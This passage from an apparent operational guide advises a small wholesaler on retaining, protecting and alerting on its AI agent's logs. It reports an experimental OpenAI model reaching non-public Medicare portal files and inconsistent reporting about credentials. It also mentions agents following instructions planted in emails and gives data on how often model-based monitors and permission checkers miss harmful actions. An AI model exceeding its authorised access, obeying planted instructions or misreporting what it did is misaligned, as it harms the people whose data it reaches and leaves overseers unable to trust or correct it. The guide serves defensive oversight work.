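| Showing a customer or insurer that the firm has not changed the log | A hash chain with an outside witness, or records signed by a party independent of the firm |

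The wholesaler should start with separate storage and add the daily email to the accountant if the office manager or IT company can still remove the lock. It should pay for signed records if a customer contract or insurance policy requires them. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log cannot show that nobody changed it before the signature, so the wholesaler has to decide about signing before a dispute arises.

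## Choosing how long to keep records and what personal data they may hold

Before turning on the lock in write-once storage, the wholesaler has to set an expiry date based on how long its records will be useful. The records need to last long enough to be there when a complaint arrives, but keeping them longer than necessary leaves the firm with a second collection of customer data to protect, search and eventually delete.

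### Working out the retention window

A record has to survive until someone notices that something went wrong, and then until someone has finished looking into it:

*retention window = longest plausible delay before anyone notices + time to investigate*

An organisation has little control over the delay when it learns of an incident from an outside party. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after 18 June, the announced date of the access.

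Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline from documents tabled in parliament. In Australian time the access was early on 19 June, which makes the gap 83 days. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency read it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the access. A server log that keeps entries for 30 days would have lost the relevant ones by 19 July, before OpenAI's review found the incident.

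The agency had good reason to want its own records. OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but later publicly listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Without logs, an organisation could not have checked either version. The portal's operators might also have shortened the delay by noticing the intrusion themselves. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach.

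One case cannot establish a typical delay, but the wholesaler can estimate its own. A customer who receives a stranger's invoice will usually complain within days. A customer who is refunded too much has little reason to mention it, so that error may take longer to find. If the outside accountant checks refunds once a quarter and takes two weeks to do it, a refund from the first day of the quarter could go unchecked for 92 + 14 = 106 days. Allowing 30 days to investigate gives 136 days, which the firm might round up to 180 in case the IT company is slow to reply. That would also cover the 84-day Medicare delay plus the same 30 days, which comes to 114.

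The time needed to investigate matters less if someone copies the relevant records on the day of the complaint. But investigations often widen. Once the office manager knows why one refund was wrong, they need to find out how many earlier refunds had the same fault, and the records that would show this may be about to expire. OpenAI's own review has widened in this way. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. A supplier's review that goes back this far could lead to a notice about an event almost a year old, and an organisation that keeps records for only 180 days would already have deleted the ones it needed.

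The retention period has to cover every log the investigation needs. If the agent log is kept for 180 days and the mail server's log for 90, from day 91 the office manager has tool calls but no mail server entries to check them against. Surapani and colleagues argue that the person whose authority an agent used should be able to contest its actions afterwards. That is hard once the only independent record has been deleted.

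### What storage costs

At 4 kilobytes each, the wholesaler's 1,600 tool calls a day produce 6.4 megabytes of logs, or 1.6 gigabytes over 250 working days. Four kilobytes is enough for identifiers, times, amounts and outcomes. If each entry also holds the full prompt and the returned text, it might average 50 kilobytes, for a yearly total of 20 gigabytes.

For years, the large cloud companies have listed standard storage at roughly 2 US cents per gigabyte a month. At 2.3 cents, storing a year of full records (20 gigabytes) would cost 46 cents a month, and a year of the smaller records (1.6 gigabytes) less than 4 cents. A searchable log service charges much more, often by the amount of data it takes in. At an assumed $5 per gigabyte, the same records would cost $100 and $8. Prices vary by region and may have changed, but even at ten times the price, plain storage would cost less than $5 a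 month.

Staff time costs far more than storage. If an hour of the office manager's time costs the firm $40, an hour a month spent checking that records arrive and expire on schedule costs $480 a year. If a customer asks for a copy of their personal data and the office manager spends three hours searching full prompts and removing other people's details, that request costs $120, more than 20 times the yearly price of storing the 20 gigabytes.

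The better reasons for a firm this size to delete records early are therefore the work of handling them and the harm if someone steals them, not the price of storage.

### When the EU AI Act's logging duties apply

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

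These duties do not apply to the wholesaler's agent. Answering customers, looking up invoices, issuing refunds and starting shipments are not among the high-risk uses the Act lists, and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. The six-month minimum is still a sensible comparison for the 180 days the firm worked out for itself.

Giving the agent a new task could make it high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes sifting job applications, evaluating workers and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Some systems that only do a narrow procedural task within a listed use are exempt, but not if they profile people. Under Article 25, a firm that puts an ordinary AI product to a high-risk use can become its provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer has. If a salesperson asked the agent to decide which sole traders may buy on credit, the owner should take legal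 advice before allowing it.

Even then, the logging duties would not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

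The qualification about control also matters to a small buyer, because a deployer cannot keep logs that the vendor never makes available. A firm planning a high-risk use should therefore check before buying that its subscription includes the logs and that it can export them before the vendor's retention period ends.

### Personal data in the log

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers any entry in the wholesaler's log that relates to an identifiable person. An invoice to a limited company may contain nothing personal beyond a contact's name, but an invoice to a sole trader is likely to be personal data throughout.

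Article 5 of the GDPR allows a firm to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no retention period for logs, so the firm has to choose one and be able to justify it. The wholesaler's calculation is a stronger justification than "we might need it one day" because it is based on the quarterly check, which could reveal a fault, and the time needed to investigate that fault.

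Data protection law can restrict keeping the same details that an investigator needs. Suppose a customer sends an email explaining that a payment is late because of an illness. When the agent reads the email, a log with content capture stores another copy of the customer's description. An investigator may need the exact words to see how they influenced the agent, but health information has extra protection under the GDPR, and the customer did not expect it to end up in a log. The same email may already exist in the mailbox, the agent's chat history and a backup.

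The GDPR also gives the firm reasons to keep a log. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, and a record of who or what opened customer data can be part of that. A log also helps the firm meet the deadline for reporting a personal data breach, such as sending one customer's personal data to another. Article 33 requires the firm to notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the firm to tell the affected people as well.

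Where possible, the notice must give the approximate number of people and records affected. A log with invoice numbers and recipients would help the office manager estimate both within the 72 hours. The firm can send further details later, and it must document every breach, even one it does not have to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, so a firm should check which version is in force.

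### Two sector rules in the United States

American firms' duties depend on their sector. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires clinics, health insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It also requires them to keep certain compliance documents for six years. The rule does not set a separate period for raw system logs, so a clinic should take advice before applying the six-year period to the record of every tool call.

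The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires many financial businesses other than banks, including mortgage brokers and tax preparers, to monitor and log what authorised users do and to detect unauthorised access to customer information. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from several parts of the rule, but not from this requirement. The definition of an authorised user includes an "agent", but in the legal sense of a person who acts for someone else. The safest course for a small broker is to log an AI agent's account as carefully as an employee's.

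The same rule generally requires these businesses to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they need it for a legitimate reason. This requirement would also cover copies of loan applications in a broker's agent log.

### Monitoring staff through the agent's log

An agent log also holds data about the people who work with the agent. If employees give the agent tasks, the log can show what they asked for, when they started work and how often they corrected the agent. At the wholesaler, an approval field with exact times would show how quickly the office manager approved each refund. That could help an investigator judge whether the approval was more than a formality, but the owner could also use it to measure the office manager's productivity.

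The GDPR protects employees as well as customers. Employees' consent is usually a weak basis for monitoring them, because they may not feel free to refuse. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew beforehand how far the monitoring would go. National law may add further requirements. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and staff can elect one in a workplace with as few as five permanent employees.

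The wholesaler should tell staff what the log contains, who can read it and why, and commit to using it for incidents and faults rather than appraisals. If the owner later used an AI system to score employees from the log, that system could count as high-risk under the AI Act, even though the agent did not.

### Ways to keep less, and what each costs an investigation

Redaction removes sensitive details before the software stores an entry. Removing passwords and card numbers takes away almost nothing an investigator needs. Rules that search free text are less reliable, since a pattern can catch an email address but miss a sentence about someone's illness. They can also remove too much. If the wholesaler's customer numbers have the same length as local telephone numbers, a rule meant for telephone numbers could erase the field needed to explain the wrong invoice. Listing the fields to keep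 and dropping everything else is safer than storing everything and searching for details to remove.

Replacing a customer number with a hash hides the number, but someone could guess a short number by trying every possibility. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, which the owner would keep away from the log. Entries about the same customer would still match each other, but the office manager would need the owner's help to identify the customer. The data remains personal data under the GDPR as long as anyone can use the key to link it to a person.

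Storing a reference to the content, such as an email's identifier, avoids making another copy, but the reference stops working if someone deletes the original before the log entry expires. If the firm deletes emails from its shared mailbox after 90 days and keeps log entries for 180, each entry will refer to a deleted email for about its last 90 days.

Two-tier retention keeps a small record for the full period and the content for a shorter one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers some guidance on what belongs in each tier. It traces incidents to the system's design, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out the task. To tell these causes apart, it recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators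 on request.

Much of that material is not sensitive. In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes prevents it from reading the order history. A record of the failed request would show the cause without storing any of the customer's conversation. The wholesaler could keep every version of the agent's instructions and tool descriptions for years, since these should contain little or no personal data. An agent's reasoning and browsing history are more sensitive, and Ezell and colleagues leave the balance between thorough analysis and privacy for future work.

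The wholesaler might keep the small record for 180 days and the full content for 30, which would mean storing about 0.8 gigabytes of small records and 1.7 gigabytes of content at any time. If a complaint arrives on day 84, the small record still shows the customer number the agent searched for, the invoice that came back, the recipient and the identifiers of the emails it read. The office manager can use these to tell a wrong search from a wrong file. But any reasoning that could have helped explain the mistake is gone, and so is the exact text that reached the model, unless the emails are still in the mailbox.

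Restricting access to a record reduces the number of people who can misuse it and keeps its content intact. The owner could hold the only login to the full content and open it for a named incident, while the storage service logs each access. This can cause delays, for instance if the owner is on holiday when a breach has to be reported by a deadline, so a second person, perhaps the outside accountant, should also be able to grant access.

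When a dispute begins, the firm has to suspend deletion of the records that bear on it, which is called a legal hold. In US federal courts, a judge can impose sanctions if a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and cannot replace it. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a firm needs for legal claims. The owner should order the hold, since the dispute may concern the office manager's choices. The hold has to cover every system involved, because the vendor, the mail server and the storage account each delete on their own schedule. It should also have a review date, so that the firm does not keep customers' data indefinitely after a complaint is settled.

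| Remedy | What it reduces | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Sensitive details in the log | Fields that the rules removed by mistake |
| Keyed hash | Readable customer numbers | Quick identification, because the owner must supply the key |
| Reference | Extra copies of content | Everything behind the reference if someone deletes the original |
| Two-tier retention | The time that full content exists | Exact text and reasoning when a complaint comes late |
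| Restricted access | The number of readers | Time, while someone grants access |
| Suspended deletion | The loss of evidence during a dispute | Nothing, but other people's data stays longer |

These choices have to fit the protections against alteration. The firm cannot remove a customer's details from a locked file until the lock expires, so the lock on full content should last only 30 days. Redacting an old entry in a hash chain causes a similar problem, because it changes that entry's fingerprint and every later one. The software can avoid this by storing the content elsewhere and putting only a keyed hash of it in the chain, so that the firm can delete the content without changing the chain. When the oldest entries in the chain expire, the software keeps the fingerprint of the last deleted entry as the starting value for the rest.

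### Liability and supplier terms

If the agent causes harm, the wholesaler probably cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer. A small firm in a similar dispute would need an exact copy of what its agent promised.

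The contract with the supplier may leave the firm to bear the loss alone. According to Dickinson Wright, the updated commercial terms of one large, unnamed AI provider make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause divides responsibility between supplier and buyer, and would not normally stop an injured customer from suing either of them. It also doesn't cancel the supplier's legal duties. Under the GDPR, for example, a company that processes personal data for the wholesaler must report a breach to it without undue delay.

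Outside such rules, a supplier may have no duty to report what its agent did. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027.

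US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction that day. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover an error such as a misdirected invoice. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that it would extend parts of the federal computer crime law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

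Hawley had earlier said the plan would cover users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. When Dickinson Wright published its analysis on 9 November, the bill had not become law, and no federal statute dealt specifically with liability for AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, a separate bill from July.

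If the Hawley and Murphy bill passed, a firm's records could help it by showing that it limited the agent's permissions and stopped the agent promptly. They could also count against the firm by showing that the agent had probed other companies' systems for weeks while nobody read the warnings.

For now, the wholesaler has more to gain from its contract with the vendor. Before renewing, the owner can ask the vendor to commit to a retention period, to preserve records on request, and to tell the firm within a fixed number of days if it discovers that the agent acted outside its permissions. A large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a 30-person firm, which would then have to rely on its own copies of the records.

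## Setting alerts that someone can answer

If the wholesaler checks its refunds only once a quarter, it could take 106 days to find an overpayment. An alert could cut that to minutes, provided someone reads it and knows what to do. In a firm without a security team, staff time is usually scarcer than software, so before choosing alert rules, the office manager should work out how many alerts the firm can answer.

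### Four kinds of trigger

Some events are serious enough to justify an alert every time. For the wholesaler, these could include a deleted customer record, a change to the agent's permissions and any refund above £200. Permission alerts should go to the owner as well as the office manager, because the manager may have made the change.

Other events matter only when there are unusually many of them. One refund is routine, but 18 in a day may not be. A count alert compares the number of events with a baseline, the usual number. It can also cover a single run. The wholesaler's agent makes about eight tool calls per run, so a run with 40 may be stuck in a loop. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats loops and needless detours as one of three main types of anomaly in agent runs, because an agent can finish its task and still waste effort.

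A sequence alert is triggered by steps that are harmless separately but suspicious together. If the agent reads customer A's record and then sends an attachment to customer B, it may be repeating the invoice mistake. The alert works only if each email has its own run identifier. Otherwise, ordinary work for several customers will set it off.

Rules like this can reveal problems that checking only the outcome would miss. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated retail conversations against five rules for using tools and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successful.

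The remaining trigger is an absence of records. The wholesaler's agent makes about 25 runs an hour, so half an hour without a record during working hours almost certainly means that the agent, the mailbox or the exporter has stopped. The same test would not work for refunds, because at ten a day, roughly three working hours in ten would pass without one. For an agent that runs rarely, the firm can schedule a harmless test run every hour and alert someone if its record doesn't appear. A separate system has to make this check, because an exporter that has stopped cannot send an alert about itself.

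| Trigger | Example at the wholesaler | Record needed | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | Someone changes the agent's permissions | Administrator or sign-in log | The owner confirms who made the change and why |
| Count | 18 refunds in a day | Payment service's log | The office manager opens the latest refunds |
| Sequence | The agent reads customer A's record, then emails an attachment to customer B | Customer, invoice, recipient and run identifier | The office manager checks the attachment |
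| Silence | No runs recorded for 30 minutes in working hours | Any log with steady traffic | The IT company checks the exporter |

A firm can use only the alerts that its product's log supports. The default metadata in Anthropic's Cowork feed supports silence alerts and counts of errors or rejected actions, but not the sequence rule.

Large organisations usually run such rules in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and raises alerts on them. The wholesaler has only 1,600 tool calls a day, so it could use scheduled searches in an ordinary log service instead.

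### Recording before alerting

The office manager should record the agent's work for two to four weeks before turning on any alert that depends on a baseline. Alerts triggered by a single event can start immediately. After the recording period, the manager can test each draft rule on the stored records and count how often it would have fired. Four weeks would give about 4,000 runs. If a rule flagged 80 of them and all 80 were harmless, its false alarm rate would be about 2%.

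The trial cannot show what share of harmful runs the rule would catch. If one run in 2,000 is harmful, 4,000 runs will contain about two, which is too few to estimate that share. The manager can instead stage some harmful runs, for example by creating two test customers and making the agent send one of them the other's invoice. Reading some of the recorded runs is also worthwhile, because a fault already present during the trial would become part of the baseline.

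The next step is to set a daily time budget for checking alerts. If the owner allows 15 minutes a day and each alert takes five minutes to check, the firm can answer three a day, which takes about 62 hours over 250 working days. All the rules share this time, so anyone who wants to add a noisy rule has to tighten or remove another. The manager can then set thresholds that fit the budget, name a person and a deadline for each alert, and review the results every month.

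### Why most alerts will be false

If a detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, false alarms will greatly outnumber real ones because harmful runs are so rare.

| | Runs a day | Share flagged | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Harmless | 199.9 | 2% | 4.00 |
| Total | 200 | | 4.09 |

About 2% of the alerts (0.09 ÷ 4.09) are real. In a working year, the office manager would check about 1,000 false alarms to find 22 harmful runs, and the detector would miss two or three others. Ignoring how rarity affects a detector's results is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising the problem for security alerts and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

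Four alerts a day would take 20 minutes, five more than the budget. To bring the average down to three, the false alarm rate has to fall below about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200). Even then, about 97% of the alerts would be false.

If false alarms arrive independently and average three a day, about one day in three will bring more than three. To limit such days to about one in 20, the average would have to be about 1.4 a day, which means a false alarm rate of about 0.7%.

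Catching more of the harmful runs barely changes the share of alerts that are real. A detector that caught all of them, with the same 2% false alarm rate, would raise that share from 2.2% to 2.4%. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 4.3%. Applying the rule only to runs where the harm can occur helps even more. If only 40 of the day's 200 runs send an attachment, a rule limited to those runs would produce 0.8 false alarms a day, and about one alert in ten would be real.

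The figure of one harmful run in 2,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in 200, about 18% of the alerts would be real. The true rate depends on what the firm counts as harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, measured a rate of unauthorised changes of 15.2% under its default definition, but 7.6% when it counted only changes visible to outsiders. The benchmark includes tasks designed to tempt agents into mistakes, so neither figure is an estimate of the rate in ordinary office work. The wholesaler will also have to decide whether a needless note on a customer's record counts as harm.

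### Choosing a threshold for counts

For a count alert, the office manager can estimate the false alarm rate from the baseline. The simplest method is the Poisson model, which assumes that events arrive independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the average is *m* a day, the probability of exactly *k* events is:

*P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!*

The chance of a false alarm is the sum of these probabilities from the threshold upwards. For an average of 10 refunds and an alert at 18, the Excel formula is 1-POISSON.DIST(17,10,TRUE), which gives 0.0143, or about one false alarm every 70 working days.

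A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but catches fewer faults. The last column in this table assumes a fault that doubles the average to 20 refunds a day.

| Alert at | Chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day | Average gap between false alarms | Chance of an alert on a day with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 refunds | 8.3% | 12 working days | 90% |
| 18 refunds | 1.4% | 70 working days | 70% |
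| 20 refunds | 0.3% | 290 working days | 53% |

A threshold of 18 is reasonable for the wholesaler. It adds about four false alarms a year, and if the fault lasted two days, the chance of at least one alert would be about 91%. A threshold of 20 would produce less than one false alarm a year but would miss the fault on nearly half the days it was present.

Real refunds may not fit the model. Customers who received damaged goods on Saturday will write on Monday, so suppose Mondays average 18 refunds and the other four weekdays average 8. The average is still 10 a day, but an alert at 18 would go off on about half of all Mondays. On the other days, a fault that doubled refunds from 8 to 16 would set it off only about a third of the time.

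Separate thresholds solve most of this problem. With the alert set at 28 on Mondays and 15 on other days, false alarms occur on about one in 58 Mondays and one in 58 other days. The chance of catching the doubled refunds on a quiet day rises from about 34% to 63%.

Bursts are harder to handle. If a lorry breaks down, a dozen customers may ask for refunds on the same morning, so their requests are not independent. The manager can check for this by comparing the variance of the daily counts with their average. The two are equal in the Poisson model. If the average were 10 but the variance 30, false alarms would occur about every 10 working days instead of every 70 under a negative binomial model, which allows for extra variation.

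One remedy is to count causes instead of refunds, so that all the refunds from one late delivery count once. The firm would still need a limit on total refunds, because a faulty agent could give every wrong refund the same cause. Another remedy is to set the threshold from the firm's own history without assuming a model. But four weeks of data include only four Mondays, too few to show what happens on one Monday in 58. The manager could start just above the highest count seen for that weekday and adjust the threshold as more data arrives. With a calendar of sales, price changes and product recalls, the manager could explain many of the exceptions.

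### Naming who responds, and stopping what cannot wait

Each alert needs one person to answer it, a deputy for holidays and a deadline. During working hours, the wholesaler's office manager might have an hour to check a refund alert, with the owner as deputy. A suspected misdirected invoice needs an answer the same day, because the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach may apply. If records stop arriving, the IT company could have until the end of the day to respond.

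Each alert should contain the run identifier, the reason it was sent and the first thing to do. Customers' details can stay in the log. The alerts must not go to the shared mailbox, where the agent might reply to them or file them away.

A deadline of an hour is too slow for some faults. Suppose the agent starts issuing one wrong refund of £40 a minute and nobody is watching for eight hours. That makes 480 refunds, or £19,200. The £200 limit on single refunds would not stop any of them. A live count alert at 18 would go out after 18 minutes, when the firm had lost £720, but it would save nothing if nobody read it until morning. Even with a reply within an hour, the loss would reach £3,120:

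*loss before anyone acts = (time until the alert + time until someone responds) × loss per minute*

A hard cap limits the loss even if nobody responds. If the software refuses every refund after the twentieth in a day, the same fault costs at most £800. On the Poisson model, legitimate refunds would exceed that cap about once in 630 working days. A limit over a shorter period would stop the fault sooner. The refund tool could allow four refunds in any ten minutes and pause on the fifth until a person restarts it, which would limit the loss to £160. If refunds arrived independently through the working day, chance alone would cause a pause about once in six years. A late lorry could cause one any morning, but the manager could restart the tool in a few minutes.

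The cap belongs in the payment service or the tool that issues refunds, because a malfunctioning model may also fail to follow an instruction to stay within it. The product may not have such a cap. Surapani and colleagues identify the main unsolved problems in authorising agents as limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions and enforcing rules while an agent is running.

The pause should cover only the risky action, so the agent can keep answering questions and tell customers a colleague will deal with their refund. With only about ten refunds a day, the wholesaler could also hold refund requests that arrive outside working hours until the next morning.

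Repeated refusals can also trigger an alert. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model checks the agent's actions and can block them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the agent and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is nobody to ask, it ends the process. The wholesaler could pause refunds after three refused attempts in a row, since an agent that keeps trying may be following instructions planted in an email.

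### What repetition does to people

Much of the research on alert fatigue comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor large organisations for attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were real attacks, and 49% were correct matches with an innocent business explanation. The wholesaler will never receive that many alerts, but it will have the same kind of innocent match, such as an accountant who legitimately receives several customers' invoices.

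Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 people to work on coding tasks with an agent that regularly asked for permission to run commands. In each session, one of these requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

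The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing these requests with automatic checks. Still, neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, and the wholesaler has a similar task. If the office manager had to approve all 200 emails a day, she or he would probably be approving them out of habit by mid-morning. Ten refunds, each shown with the order and the customer's complaint, would get more attention.

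In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of its individual permission requests but 39% of its proposed plans. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

A firm on Anthropic's Team plan should check now whether a person or the software is approving its agent's actions. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic checks would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps the following week. An office manager who expects to approve every refund may find that the software has started approving them.

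### Reading the most important alerts first

For days with more alerts than staff have time to read, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, propose scoring every alert by risk and reading from the highest score down until time runs out, instead of setting a fixed threshold. They tested five scoring methods on eight sets of security alerts from one company's network and four test networks. They judged each method by the chance that it ranks a real alert above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

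Ranking alerts by the severity that the rule's writer assigned scored 0.72 on average. The best single method, at 0.87, counted how many different types of alert occurred on the same computer at around the same time. A weighted combination of methods reached 0.92, even when Uetz and colleagues chose the weights without using the dataset under test. Ranking by rarity did worse than guessing on average, so an alert that nobody has seen before is not necessarily important.

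These were simulated cyberattacks rather than mistakes by business agents, but the best method is easy to copy. For example, a run that sets off the attachment rule, contains two errors and has 40 tool calls should rank above a run that sets off only one rule. Ranking at the end of the day also works better than ranking each alert as it arrives. When the software could use only earlier alerts, the average score for methods that look for clusters of alerts fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Urgent alerts should therefore bypass the ranking.

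Whether someone can still intervene also matters. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should weigh the likely impact, the effort of checking and the chance to act, as well as the probability of an error. When reviewers could check 20% of the outputs, this ranking did almost the same as ranking by risk alone on one of the paper's two measures. Its advantage on the other measure depended on assumptions about which errors people could correct. The idea still makes sense for the wholesaler, which should check a doubtful shipment that leaves at four o'clock before an equally doubtful one that left yesterday.

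### Reviewing the rules every month

At the monthly review, the office manager should check how many alerts arrived, how many were real, how long they took to handle and how many nobody answered. If the number of unanswered alerts is rising, the budget is too small or the rules are too noisy.

People usually respond to a noisy rule by adding an exception. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. The maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when they applied to the collection's only rule for a particular method of attack.

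Many of those exceptions may still be justified, and a shared collection may not become outdated in the same way as one firm's settings. But people add exceptions to solve an immediate problem, and usually nobody is responsible for removing them. The wholesaler can counter this by giving every exception a reason, an owner and an expiry date.

Some exceptions are also easy to exploit. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would cover any program whose author chose a suitable file name. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if its invoice rule ignored every recipient with the display name "Accounts", because a stranger could choose that name. The exception should match the accountant's full email address and the customers whose invoices the accountant handles.

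### Letting a model screen the logs

A language model could read far more of the log than the office manager can, and several security products offer this. Test scores can make such screening look better than it would be in practice. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 network security alerts, half of which were real. Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 96 correctly but wrongly accepted four of the 50 false alerts as real. At that 8% error rate, a model screening the wholesaler's harmless runs would raise 16 false alarms a day. Newer models may do better, but the same problem applies to any test in which harmful cases are as common as harmless ones. Half of the *TrajAD* test set also consists of anomalies.

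Using a model to dismiss alerts is riskier than using it to raise them. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model reviewed alerts and selected which ones to show an analyst. It cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also dismissed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had detected part of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the system had detected, 12 to 17 were removed from the analysts' queue entirely.

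In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied why models dismiss real attacks. They replayed four days of activity from a simulated company network and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the logs before deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to a person. Each of the five common designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

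The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened. When searches for related activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This would be a serious weakness at the wholesaler if its database did not log reads, because a search for reads would always find nothing. Asking the same agent to review its decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

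Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides, with stronger evidence required to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to a person. That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules, and nothing else, would have missed only five attack alerts, fewer than the system missed, with no false alarms. Nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, but it is a good reason to try a simple rule before paying for a model.

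Models can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's automatic mode does this in two stages. A quick check, tuned to be suspicious, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more harmful actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded what the user authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed after both checks could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

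Even a rate of 0.4% is too high if the model checks every tool call. The wholesaler's budget allows three alerts a day, and 0.4% of its 1,600 daily tool calls is more than six. If the model checked only refunds and outgoing emails, about 210 actions a day, it would raise roughly one alert a day.

The design would also need changes. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions. Such a checker could not have caught the wrong invoice if the database had returned it for a correct search. At the wholesaler, a customer's message starts the run, but customers have no authority over refunds, so the checker would have to compare each action with the office manager's rules instead of the customer's request.

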